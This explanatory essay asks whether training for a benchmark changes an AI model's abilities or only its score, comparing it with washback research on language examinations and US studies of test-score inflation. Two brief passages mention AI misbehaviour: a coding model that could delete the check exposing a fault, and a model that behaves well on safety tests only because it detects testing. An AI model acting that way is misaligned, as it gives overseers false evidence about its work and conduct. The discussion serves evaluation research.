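# Does training for a benchmark change how an AI system behaves, or only its score?

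## What training for a benchmark can change, and how to tell

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers and customers use the scores to compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so developers can train for them, and scores tend to rise when they do. Teachers similarly prepare students for known examinations, and researchers on language testing call the effect of a test on teaching and learning "washback". When a score rises after such preparation, the system may have improved at what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure, or mainly at the benchmark itself, with several possibilities in between.

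### Benchmarks and the training of language models

In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. Their example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it is identical to the stored one. Social scientists use the term *construct* for a quantity like mathematical reasoning, which can't be measured directly the way height can. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models.

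The problems in GSM8K matter mostly as a sample. Bean and colleagues note that the items in any benchmark are in effect drawn from a much larger set of possible items, and that a score matters for what it implies about the rest. A sample can mislead even before anybody trains for it. For example, contestants sit the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers.

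A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large and varied body of text, which gives it a broad base of information. Post-training then refines the model. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good responses to a set of prompts. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and the training process rewards some and penalises others, making responses like the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can often supply the reward by comparing the final answer with a stored solution or running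 the code.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few models whose developers have published the whole training process. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their larger model took about 56 days to train and evaluate, with about 47 spent on pretraining and the stages attached to it and nine on post-training. Pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens. A shorter "midtraining" stage followed, on a mixture that included substantial task data for mathematics, code and question answering.

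The Olmo 3 team used benchmarks at almost every step. They built a suite of them to guide decisions about training data, ran evaluations to choose which saved versions of the model to keep, and tried four learning rates in supervised fine-tuning and evaluated the results. As precautions, they aimed changes in the data at a broad capability such as coding, rather than at a single benchmark, and did not run Olmo 3 on four held-out benchmarks until release. Using benchmarks this way is not unusual or improper. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they get the results they want, and it is hard to see how anyone could develop a model without some feedback of this kind.

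Developers also have commercial reasons to care about particular scores. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a game-theoretic analysis of public rankings, starts from the observation that leaderboards shape how people compare and promote models, which gives developers a motive to spend post-training effort on the ranking itself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point informally on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He suggested that researchers who design reinforcement learning tasks want good evaluation results at release, so they ask what training would help. He thought this happened inadvertently. His account is partly hearsay, but it describes a plausible way a team could train for a benchmark without deciding to.

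*Benchmark-targeted training* here means any training or model selection that uses knowledge of a published evaluation to raise the score on it. The term does not imply misconduct. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, likewise regard what they call "training on the test task" as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, as long as the model is not trained on the test data itself.

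### How close the training comes to the test

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "A baker makes 48 rolls, sells three quarters of them, and then bakes 10 more. How many rolls are there now?" The answer is 22. A developer could prepare a model for this question in several ways, some much closer to the test than others.

The kind of training closest to the benchmark itself is training on its questions and answers. This is the usual meaning of data contamination, and it can happen by accident, because pretraining data come largely from the web and people post benchmarks there. A developer can look for it by searching the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test.

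That search fails if the training data contain the same problem in other words, such as a German translation or a version in which "a quarter of the 48 rolls were left" before the second batch. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls training examples *semantic duplicates* if they match a test item in substance but not in wording. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) puts rewordings in the same class as verbatim copies because neither could have reached the training data if the benchmark's makers had kept its questions private.

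Keeping a test private does not stop developers from training a model on new items of the same type. A problem about a florist who has 60 tulips, sells two thirds and receives 15 more has different numbers and a different story from the one about the baker's rolls, but a model trained on thousands of such problems will have practised the same type of question. Benchmark makers often publish training sets for this kind of practice. The training recipe in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), for example, uses the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, another mathematics benchmark, for reinforcement learning. Developers can also have another model write imitation questions in bulk. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, by Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, reserves the colloquial term *benchmaxxing* for training on synthetic data that closely resemble a benchmark without containing its test items,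 although other writers use it more loosely for any optimisation toward a leaderboard.

The developer can also move further from the test by having the model practise only the answer format. A model that writes "There are twenty-two rolls" may fail an exact-match rule that accepts only "22". Practice on unrelated questions, with each answer ending in a bare number on the last line, would remove that formatting problem. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed call for structured output formats, which can themselves be difficult for a model.

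Finally, a developer can train several versions of a model without reference to the benchmark and then release whichever scores highest. This is a sensible way to find the best version if they really differ in ability. But every score contains some luck, so choosing the highest favours lucky versions, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose ten versions would all get 70% right in the long run, and the developer tests each on 400 questions. Chance alone moves a typical score by about 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score around 73.5% on average, even though all ten are equally good. Halving the winner's expected overstatement takes roughly four times as many tasks, according to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which analyses this problem for public leaderboards.

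This ordering doesn't reliably show how honest the training was or how much the model learned from it. People learn arithmetic by working through many new problems, and a model might learn it that way too. Angulo and colleagues take a similar view of contamination in general, counting prior exposure as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the capability claimed for it. We can therefore conclude little from the form of the training alone, and have to find out what the training changed.

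### Four things that may change

*Practised content* is the tasks, facts and question types that a model has seen in training. A model that has memorised the baker's question, and returns 22 on seeing its opening words, has gained practised content. It may still return 22 when the question is changed so that the baker starts with 80 rolls.

A model's *answering method* is the format, length and style of its answers, and whether it guesses or abstains when it is unsure. For example, a model that already worked out the right number might learn to put it alone on the last line, which changes its answering method but not its arithmetic.

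*Underlying capability* is what a model can do on unfamiliar tasks that call on the same construct as the benchmark. If practice on word problems leaves a model better at keeping track of quantities, it should also do better on a train timetable or household budget unlike anything in the training data. A gain may extend to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls *shallow generalisation*. Sutskever offered Patel a human comparison. One student practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. The comparison describes a person whose skill is real but narrower than the contest results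 suggest, though it proves nothing about models.

A *disposition* is what a model tends to do when it could do otherwise. For example, a coding model given a failing program may be able both to repair the fault and to delete the check that exposes it. Training that makes the model repair the fault more often changes its disposition, even if its programming ability stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws the same distinction in its glossary, which defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Dispositions and answering methods can be hard to separate. Admitting uncertainty is a way of answering, but a model that does so in every context and with every user has acquired something close to a disposition.

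Given these distinctions, asking whether training changed "the model" or "only the score" is usually too coarse. Training changes a model's weights either way, and a particular model's score seldom rises much unless its answers to the test questions have changed. "Only the score" best fits the case where someone picks the highest scorer from ten equally good versions, because that version scored highest by luck and no model has improved. A model that has learned to put its answer where a scoring program looks for it has changed in a way that is useful to someone who feeds its output into other software. But the change is small, and reporting it as progress in mathematical reasoning would be a mistake.

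### Comparing gains on two tests

The basic way to tell how far a gain extends is to give the model a *parallel test*, which measures the same construct as the targeted test, has a known difficulty relative to it, and was not a target of the training. *Transfer* is the part of the gain on the targeted test that also shows up on the parallel test (or in real use, which is harder to measure).

Some of the gain on either test would have come anyway, since further training of almost any kind may help a little. The calculation therefore needs a comparison model, which starts from the same point and receives the same amount of further training without the targeting. Subtracting its gain on each test leaves the net gain, and

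transfer = net gain on the parallel test ÷ net gain on the targeted test.

The following figures are invented.

| | Targeted test | Parallel test |
|---|---|---|
| Model with targeted training | 60 to 80 (+20) | 60 to 65 (+5) |
| Comparison model | 60 to 63 (+3) | 60 to 63 (+3) |
| Net gain | 17 | 2 |

Of the 17 points that the targeting added, 2 carry over, so transfer is 2/17, or about 12%. Without the comparison model, the estimate would have been 5/20, or 25%.

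Thankaraj and colleagues define a closely related quantity, the Inflation Score. They take the gap between a model's accuracy on the benchmark and its accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same capability, then subtract the same gap for a baseline model trained without the added data. In the invented example, the gap is 15 points for the targeted model and zero for the comparison model, so the Inflation Score is 15 points. The score is the difference between the two net gains, whereas transfer is their ratio.

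Both calculations assume that the two tests are equally difficult, or that the analyst knows how their difficulty differs and adjusts for it. On a much harder parallel test, a real improvement might turn few wrong answers into right ones, and 12% would then be too low. The calculations also assume that a point on one test represents about as much improvement as a point on the other. Finally, scores on both tests must start well below the maximum, because a model that starts at 95 on the parallel test cannot gain 17 points.

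Chance matters too, especially for a numerator as small as 2. If the parallel test had 500 questions and the two models' errors were independent, the difference between 65 and 63 would have a standard error of about 3 points. The data would then be compatible with no transfer, and with transfer of a third or more.

It is harder to judge whether the second test measures the same construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the usual evidence. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on, say, a geography quiz. Otherwise, both may reflect only a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues used a version of this idea to group their evaluations. They collected 23,000 scores from 70 models and treated two benchmarks as measuring similar constructs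 if the models ranked in a similar order on both.

The effects a parallel test can detect also depend on what it shares with the targeted test. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) relies on comparing a published question with a paraphrase, which changes only the wording. A model that memorised the published question should do better on the original, while a model with the skill should do equally well on both. But a model that has practised this type of question extensively would also pass that check. Fresh questions in the same format can catch memorised answers, but they can't distinguish learning the format from gaining capability, because knowing the format helps on both tests. Separating the two requires either a parallel test in a different format or a comparison model that has also practised the format.

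Dispositions raise a further difficulty because what matters is how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. A model may behave as well on a second safety test as on the first only because it detects that both are tests, and the calculation would still show full transfer.

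## What language examinations changed in the classroom

A parallel test can show how far a gain extends, but it doesn't directly show the preparation behind it. Researchers on language teaching have observed that preparation by sitting in classrooms and recording what teachers did when an examination changed. Their studies of washback found that a new examination could change the content of lessons fairly quickly. Teaching methods changed much less, or changed only for some teachers.

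### An effect that most people took for granted

The belief that teachers teach to the test is much older than the research on it. *Washback in Language Testing* (Bailey, 1999), a review for the American testing organisation ETS, quotes many versions of this belief. In one, from 1988, Gary Buck was writing about English in Japan, where university entrance examinations decided much of a young person's future. He thought teachers and students naturally fit their classroom work to an important test, especially when pass rates are used to measure the teacher's success, and that the effect could be good or bad.

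Elana Shohamy, another researcher whom Bailey quotes, described how central education agencies introduced external tests to impose new curricula, textbooks and teaching methods. She gave new tests of spoken English in Israel as an example. The reasoning was that if teachers will teach whatever the examination contains, a ministry that wants more speaking in lessons can put speaking in the examination.

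*Does Washback Exist?* (1993), by Charles Alderson and Dianne Wall, criticized the evidence that examinations change teaching. Many people had asserted the effect, but few had observed classrooms to check for it. Asking teachers is not a good substitute, since a teacher may sincerely report that an examination dominates her lessons when an observer would notice little difference.

Alderson and Wall also thought that the word "washback" covered too many things, and they split it into fifteen hypotheses. The two broadest are that a test influences teaching and that it influences learning. More specific ones are that a test influences what teachers teach, how they teach it, the rate and order in which they cover it, and the degree and depth of their teaching, and each of these has a matching hypothesis about learners. Another is that a test influences attitudes to the content and methods of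 a course. Two more are that tests with important consequences have washback and that tests without them have none. The last two are that a test affects all teachers and learners and that it affects only some of them.

If an examination board adds a letter-writing question, a teacher might spend a week on letters that she used to spend on poems, which changes the content of her course. She might also move letters forward to the autumn, which changes the order. But she may still dictate a model letter for pupils to copy, as she always has. If she starts having them draft a letter and revise it for a particular reader, she has changed how she teaches. The finding that "the test influenced teaching" could describe any of these changes, just as "training changed the model" could describe a new answer format or a new ability.

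The two also distinguished good washback from a good test. A badly designed test might still get pupils to do their homework and teachers to prepare their lessons more carefully.

### A new English examination in Sri Lanka

Alderson and Wall had been working on a case in Sri Lanka that suited these questions well. Pupils there take a national O-level examination at about sixteen, and in 1988 they sat a new version of the English paper. It accompanied a new textbook series, *English Every Day*, which taught English for practical uses such as reading notices and writing letters. The examination's designers wanted it to reinforce that approach. Wall calls this kind of examination a "lever for change" in a later book on the project, *The Impact of High-Stakes Examinations on Classroom Teaching*.

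The researchers organised six rounds of classroom observation, in which observers recorded lessons on a standard schedule. In October and November 1991 they also interviewed teachers in groups. The interviews mattered because an observer can see that a lesson is about letter writing, but not whether the teacher chose letters because of the examination, the textbook or her own taste.

Wall and Alderson (1992), in *Examining Washback*, found that the examination clearly affected what teachers taught. Teachers worked through the textbook for much of the year, but many turned to past papers and commercial practice books as the examination approached. Some gave less time to listening and speaking, which the examination did not test. Teachers also modelled their own classroom tests on the examination. However, the observers found little or no effect on teaching method. A teacher could take the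 kind of passage that the designers wanted pupils to read and teach it like any other, reading it aloud and explaining the words.

The content finding is hard to attribute to the examination. The designers had matched the examination to the textbook, so either could explain a lesson on letter writing, and the whole country took the examination, so there were no comparable schools without it. The swing to past papers is better evidence, because nothing in the textbook would explain it. The finding on method is less affected by this problem because there was so little change to explain, though it depends on what the observation schedule could detect.

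Wall and Alderson offered several explanations for why teaching methods had not changed. An examination paper can show teachers what their pupils will have to do, but not how to prepare them for it. Many teachers had not understood the approach behind the new textbooks, and too few had received training in it or the guides that explained it. So even teachers who were willing to do what the designers hoped for might not know how. Wall's book describes a broader range of factors that altered the intended outcome, including features of the examination itself, the educational setting, the teachers and the learners.

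### The same teacher with and without the test

A national examination leaves researchers no comparison group, but a school that teaches both examination classes and ordinary ones provides something close to one. Alderson and Liz Hamp-Lyons studied such a school, a language institute in the United States, in *TOEFL Preparation Courses* (1996). TOEFL is a test of English that many American universities require of foreign applicants. Preparation classes for it had a reputation for being dull and full of practice questions, and people blamed the test. The researchers interviewed teachers and students, and observed two teachers who each taught both TOEFL preparation and ordinary English classes. If the test determined how people teach, the two teachers' TOEFL lessons should have resembled each other and differed from their ordinary lessons.

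The TOEFL classes differed from the ordinary ones in some ways, such as having less laughter, but the two teachers differed from each other at least as much. Alderson and Hamp-Lyons concluded that TOEFL affected both what and how teachers taught, though not to the same degree or in the same way for each teacher. This makes it hard to blame the test alone for bad lessons, since lessons for the same test could be quite different.

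Yoshinori Watanabe published a study with a similar design in Japan the same year. Critics there blamed university entrance examinations for the survival of grammar-translation, a method in which students analyse sentences and translate them into their own language. Only some universities' examinations included translation questions, so if the critics were right, a teacher who prepared students for both kinds of examination should have taught differently for each. Watanabe observed two teachers at a private cram school and found that translation questions did not affect their teaching in the same way. He suggested that the difference might come from the teachers' education and experience, their beliefs about good teaching, or the time of year when he observed them.

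Each of these studies compared only two teachers. That is enough to refute the claim that a test makes everyone teach alike, but not to estimate how many teachers would change their teaching in response to a given test.

Liying Cheng's research in Hong Kong covered more people. From 1996, the city's main school-leaving examination had a new English paper with more emphasis on tasks that resemble real uses of the language. Cheng surveyed teachers and students and observed lessons as the change came in. Publishers revised their textbooks before the first candidates sat the new paper, and schools adopted the new books quickly. Teachers brought in activities that resembled the new tasks, such as role play and group discussion, but how they ran lessons in general changed slowly and with difficulty. Cheng also introduced the term "washback intensity", which Bailey quotes, for how strongly an examination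 affects each area of teaching and learning. The term is useful because an examination can affect materials much more than method.

Role play is hard to classify as a change in content or in method. A teacher who adds it because it is in the examination has changed what her pupils do in class, but she may run it as she ran her old drills, choosing the lines herself and correcting every mistake. Researchers who count activities will record a change in method, while those who observe how she conducts them may record none. This probably explains some of the disagreement over whether tests change how teachers teach. Some also comes from researchers who accept teachers' accounts of their own lessons as evidence of what happened.

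In a 2023 thesis on a new English diploma examination in Oman, Al Hinai also concluded that introducing an examination to change teaching does not always produce the results its sponsors want. The research combined a nationwide survey of teachers with interviews and classroom observation.

### Whether preparation raised scores

Observing lessons cannot show what students learned from them, so Anthony Green measured the progress of students preparing to enter British universities in *Washback to Learning Outcomes* (2007). Many of these universities accept IELTS, an English test whose academic writing paper asks candidates to describe information such as a chart and to write a short essay. Green compared IELTS preparation courses with academic English courses that did not prepare students for the test, and with courses that combined the two. He gave 476 students tests and questionnaires at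 the start and end of their courses, then analysed their gains on the IELTS writing test.

Green found no clear advantage for focused test preparation. Students on general academic courses improved their IELTS writing about as much as students on courses aimed at IELTS. By the previous section's calculation, the targeting produced little or no net gain on IELTS, so there was no gain whose transfer could be measured. One plausible reason is that the courses overlapped, since organising an argument and supporting it with reasons helps with both university essays and the short essay in the test.

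The students were not assigned to courses at random, which weakens the comparison. *A critical review of five language washback studies from 1995-2007* notes that the effect of a test-preparation course is often hard to separate from the effects of motivation, earlier learning experience and age. Green accounted for many such factors in his analysis, but students on different courses may have differed in ways he did not measure. The result also comes from a single writing test, so it may not apply to multiple-choice tests, where familiarity with the questions might matter more.

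### Messick's account of test design

If test preparation can lead to good or bad teaching, some tests presumably encourage good teaching more than others do. *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (Messick, 1996) linked this difference to validity, roughly how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from test scores. It treated washback as one of the consequences that bear on validity, and identified two faults that a test should minimise.

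*Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. For example, a test of English that contains only reading and writing leaves out conversation. Its scores may be accurate for reading and writing, but a teacher who wants good results has a reason to drop conversation from her lessons. This happened in Sri Lanka, where the examination left out listening and speaking and some teachers stopped teaching them.

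*Construct-irrelevant difficulty* means that something other than the skill being tested makes a test harder. Suppose a listening test requires written answers and gives no credit for misspelt words. A student who understands every word of the recording can fail because of poor spelling, and a teacher may sensibly spend listening lessons on spelling. Messick's wider work on validity also covers the opposite fault, in which an irrelevant clue makes a test easier. If the longest option in a multiple-choice question is usually the right one, students can raise their scores by learning to pick it.

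These faults would do little harm if nobody prepared for the test. A test of reading and writing may be a reasonable guide to students' English in general, as long as schools also teach speaking and students who are good at one skill tend to be good at the others. Once teachers respond to the test by dropping speaking, the score is no longer a reasonable guide to how well students speak, and students may learn less of the language.

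Both faults also occur in benchmarks. The easy arithmetic of the AIME is a case of underrepresentation, and an exact-match rule that rejects a correct number written in words adds an irrelevant difficulty.

Messick's remedy was to test the skill as directly as possible. Bailey quotes his view that tests with good washback are likely to include "authentic and direct samples" of listening, speaking, reading and writing. A student should hardly notice the move from a learning exercise to a test exercise. Practising for such a test would be much the same as practising the language.

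Messick was more cautious than some of the reformers of his time. By his account, American educational reformers put great faith in performance assessments, in which students carry out a task rather than choose among given answers. Some of them claimed that authentic and direct assessments were likely to be "systemically valid", by which they roughly meant that introducing the test improves learning. Because good and bad teaching both occur without any test, Messick would count a practice as washback only if evidence linked it to the introduction and use of a particular test. This partly answers Alderson and Wall's point that a poor test may accompany good teaching. He advised building validity into a test and expecting good washback as a likely result, rather than treating good washback as proof that the test is valid.

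The account explains the pressure that a test creates better than it explains how teachers respond. A teacher whose pupils face a narrow examination has a reason to teach narrowly, and a better examination removes that reason. But the Sri Lankan examination was meant to encourage a better way of teaching reading and writing, and teachers still taught much as before, because a well-designed examination does not train teachers to use a new method.

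### Conditions linked to better teaching

Arthur Hughes had already given practical advice on this in a 1989 textbook for language teachers, and Bailey lists his seven suggestions. Five are about the test:

- test the abilities that you want students to develop;
- sample them widely and unpredictably;
- test them directly;
- judge candidates against a stated standard rather than against one another;
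- base tests of achievement on the objectives of the course.

The other two are to make sure that students and teachers understand the test, and to support teachers who need help. Unpredictable sampling matters because a teacher who knows that the paper always contains a letter of complaint can have her pupils memorise one. Hughes drew on his research and his experience of designing tests and training teachers. His advice is sensible, but nobody had tested the seven suggestions separately to see which made a difference.

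A test can follow all of this advice and still have little effect because nobody cares about the result. In a review of the field, Green (2013) therefore separates the direction of washback, meaning whether it is good or bad, from its intensity, which depends partly on how important the test is to the people preparing for it. An important test can have intense but bad washback, as when a narrow test decides who gets a university place.

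Research on washback has grown a great deal since the 1990s. *Three decades of research on washback (1993–2023)* (Xie and Jia, 2025) mapped the empirical studies in applied linguistics journals, which number 243 according to a later review, *Impact and Washback in Language Teaching* (Sumarni, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). The later review covers 51 works, more than half of them published since 2020. No single feature of test design predicted the direction of washback in every setting, not even how fully the test covered the ability it was meant to measure. The reviewers consider teachers' beliefs about whether a test is valid and fair the strongest predictor. Teachers who trusted a test tended to teach the language it was meant to measure, while those who distrusted it often narrowed their teaching even when the test was well designed.

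In one study in the review, teachers at a Thai university understood assessment well and had helped design the exit examination. They combined preparation for it with practice in real communication. The worst effects appeared where schools pushed teachers to raise scores, for instance by using the scores to judge them. Learners' beliefs also seemed to matter. Those who thought a test reflected their real ability worked on their English, while those who thought it arbitrary looked for ways to game it. In Nepal, parents' expectations and competition among pupils led to intensive test practice after school, which the design of the test alone could not explain.

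This review is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of measurements. Sumarni and colleagues summarised the studies in words and did not combine their results statistically, so "strongest predictor" is their judgement, not a calculated result. Their account of the search is also inconsistent. They report no duplicates among 247 records from several overlapping databases, which is hard to believe, and then list 13 records excluded for duplicate content. Still, their emphasis on people and circumstances fits the earlier classroom studies. TESOL's *What Can Teachers Learn From 35 Washback Studies?* (2025) similarly concludes that personal attributes and a test's setting influence its effects. It also recommends test tasks close to ordinary classroom activities, so that students don't have to study separately for the test.

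### Teachers' methods and models' answers

The nearest equivalent in AI of a teacher's method, such as having pupils revise their drafts, is the developer's training procedure, such as the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model's answering method is closer to a pupil's examination technique, such as planning an essay before starting it or guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty. The classroom studies found that examinations change the content of teaching but hardly touch its method. They do not suggest that examination technique is hard to change, so they are not a reason to expect benchmark-targeted training to change a model's practised content but leave its answering method alone.

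A teacher can also ignore the examination, either because she disagrees with it or because nobody has shown her another way to teach. A model ordinarily can't ignore its training, since the training algorithm adjusts its weights directly. Its developers can ignore a benchmark, so the findings on beliefs and institutional pressure apply more naturally to them. A company that judges its research teams by leaderboard positions is somewhat like a school that judges its teachers by pass rates. Training for a benchmark may also be more intense than preparing for an examination, because a class has a few hours of English a week and a limited supply of past papers, while a developer can generate thousands of practice problems and train a model on all of them.

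Messick's account applies better to AI systems, because it concerns how a test relates to what it is meant to measure, whoever is preparing for it. If a benchmark leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, a model can gain points without improving at the missing part. His account does not predict how much the score gain will overstate the improvement, and watching lessons cannot reveal the amount. That requires a second test, which researchers studying score inflation in schools have used.

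## How much of a school test gain appears on a second test

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the knowledge or skill behind them. American researchers began looking for it in the 1980s, when many states and school districts made their achievement tests *high-stakes*, meaning that the results brought rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools. To find out how much of a gain on such a test was real, researchers looked at scores on another test in the same subject that carried no consequences, so teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for it.

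In 1988 John Cannell reported that almost every state, and most districts, described their pupils as above the national average. This became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. A real rise in achievement could explain part of it, because publishers calculated the "national average" from pupils who had sat the test years earlier. But a follow-up study by Robert Linn and two co-authors suggested that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious, because independent national results did not support them.

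### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers had had no reason to prepare for it for four years.

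The district reported its results as grade equivalents, which give the point in schooling at which a score is typical. A score of 3.7 is typical of pupils seven months into third grade, when the district gave its tests. The median school's mathematics results were as follows.

| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old test, last year of official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New test, first year | 3.7 |
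| 1990 | New test, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old test, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

Between 1987 and 1990, the median school's score on the district's new test rose from 3.7 to 4.3, or about six months of schooling. On the old test, the district's schools scored about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Teachers had probably prepared pupils for the old test too while it still counted, so the drop doesn't show that pupils knew less mathematics. It is fairer to compare results on tests that teachers were not used to preparing for. The median school scored 3.7 on the new test in its first year and 3.7 on the old test in 1990, once the researchers had adjusted the old test's result to norms about as recent as the new test's. So the gain on the new test may owe little to better mathematics.

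About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, so their scores can be compared without assuming that two separate groups were alike. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new test and the 51st on the old one.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count seems unlikely to explain the gap. To check, the researchers gave another sample of about 136 pupils a parallel form of the new test, with different questions of the same kinds, a few weeks after the official sitting. These pupils' median in mathematics was at the 78th percentile both times, although practice from the first sitting could have hidden some lack of effort. The result also suggests that pupils had not just memorised particular questions. What they had learned carried over to new questions from the same publisher's test, but much less to another publisher's test of the same subject. A check that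 used only new questions in the familiar format would therefore have missed the gap.

The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as the district's new test but included other question types, such as open-ended questions. Those questions might be harder for any pupil, so the researchers used pupils in two other districts to adjust for difficulty. After the adjustment, the district's pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading than they had on the district's test.

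The reading results were less consistent. The median school did no worse on the old reading test in 1990 than on the new one, although its results had slipped by about four months since 1986. The study also covered only one grade in one district, and its authors called the findings preliminary. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps complains that the case for score inflation rests on too little evidence, including this study of an unnamed district with unnamed tests. The complaint is fair because nobody else can check the results, but the researchers could get access only by keeping the names secret. Another district withdrew a few weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

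### State tests and the national assessment

In later studies, researchers were able to name the places and the tests because the federal government already ran a suitable second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples pupils in every participating state. Schools have little to gain from preparing for NAEP. It can also cover more of a subject than an ordinary exam because each pupil answers only some of its questions.

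In the early 1990s, Kentucky introduced a state test, KIRIS, that relied partly on performance tasks, which many reformers hoped would be worth teaching to. Education Week (1998) reported that teachers could earn millions of dollars in bonuses statewide if scores rose, while schools that fell short could face outside intervention. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject at elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

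RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) found that fourth-grade reading scores rose steeply on KIRIS, the state's test, but not at all on NAEP. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but far less on NAEP. In an earlier survey, *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), teachers attributed the initial gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. Replacing multiple-choice questions with performance tasks did not prevent inflation, so Messick's caution about such assessments was reasonable.

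Texas became the best-known case because its gains were so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared gains on the state's test, TAAS, with gains on NAEP. Because the two tests use different scales, they measured gains in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.31 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the original distribution to about the 62nd percentile.

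Fourth-grade reading is the easiest result to use for a calculation, because the figures for both tests run from 1994 to 1998. White pupils in Texas gained 0.31 on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Nationally, white pupils gained about 0.05 on NAEP over the same period. Only Texas used TAAS, so there is no national figure to subtract from the gain on that test. If we assume that it would also have been 0.05, the calculation from the first section gives

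transfer = (0.13 − 0.05) ÷ (0.31 − 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 31%.

Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, as much as 0.49 in one group. Their NAEP gain was 0.15, but similar pupils elsewhere improved at least as much, so the same calculation gives no transfer. These estimates may understate what high-stakes testing achieved, because other states were also introducing such tests and the rest of the country is not a true comparison group.

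Texas looks better in fourth-grade mathematics, where its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group. That was well above the national improvement. The gains on TAAS were even larger, though they covered slightly different years. Some of the TAAS gain in mathematics may therefore have been real.

Inflation can also distort comparisons between groups. By 1998, the gap between white and black pupils' average scores was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP, having shrunk substantially on TAAS and grown slightly on NAEP. Klein and colleagues thought that schools with many poor and minority pupils might have spent more time on test preparation, but they also noted that some pupils had reached the top of the TAAS scale, which would make the gap look smaller.

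The same researchers gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state's mathematics test, TAAS, had almost no correlation (0.02) with its average on the researchers' own mathematics test. Klein and colleagues declined to generalise from these schools because they were few and came from one part of Texas.

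In 1996 Chicago began to hold back pupils who scored too low on a standard test and to put weak schools on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) compared the city's scores with their earlier trend and with those of other large Midwestern cities. Scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better on a separate, low-stakes state test. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from test-specific skills and greater effort by pupils. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and shifted teaching away from science and social studies, which did not count.

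### Seven ways to respond to a test

A gap between two tests doesn't show what teachers did to produce it. In *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (2001), Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton proposed sorting types of test preparation by how they affect what scores mean. Koretz later set out seven responses in his book *Measuring Up*. The examples in this table are illustrations.

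| Response | Example in a mathematics class | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching more | Adding a lesson each week | Real gain |
| Working harder | Setting more demanding homework | Real gain |
| Working more effectively | Finding a clearer way to explain fractions | Real gain |
| Reallocation | Moving time from geometry to fractions | Real gain, inflation or both |
| Alignment | Matching lessons to the state's standards | Real gain, inflation or both |
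| Coaching | Practising the way the paper words its questions | Real gain, inflation or both |
| Cheating | Correcting pupils' answer sheets | Inflation only |

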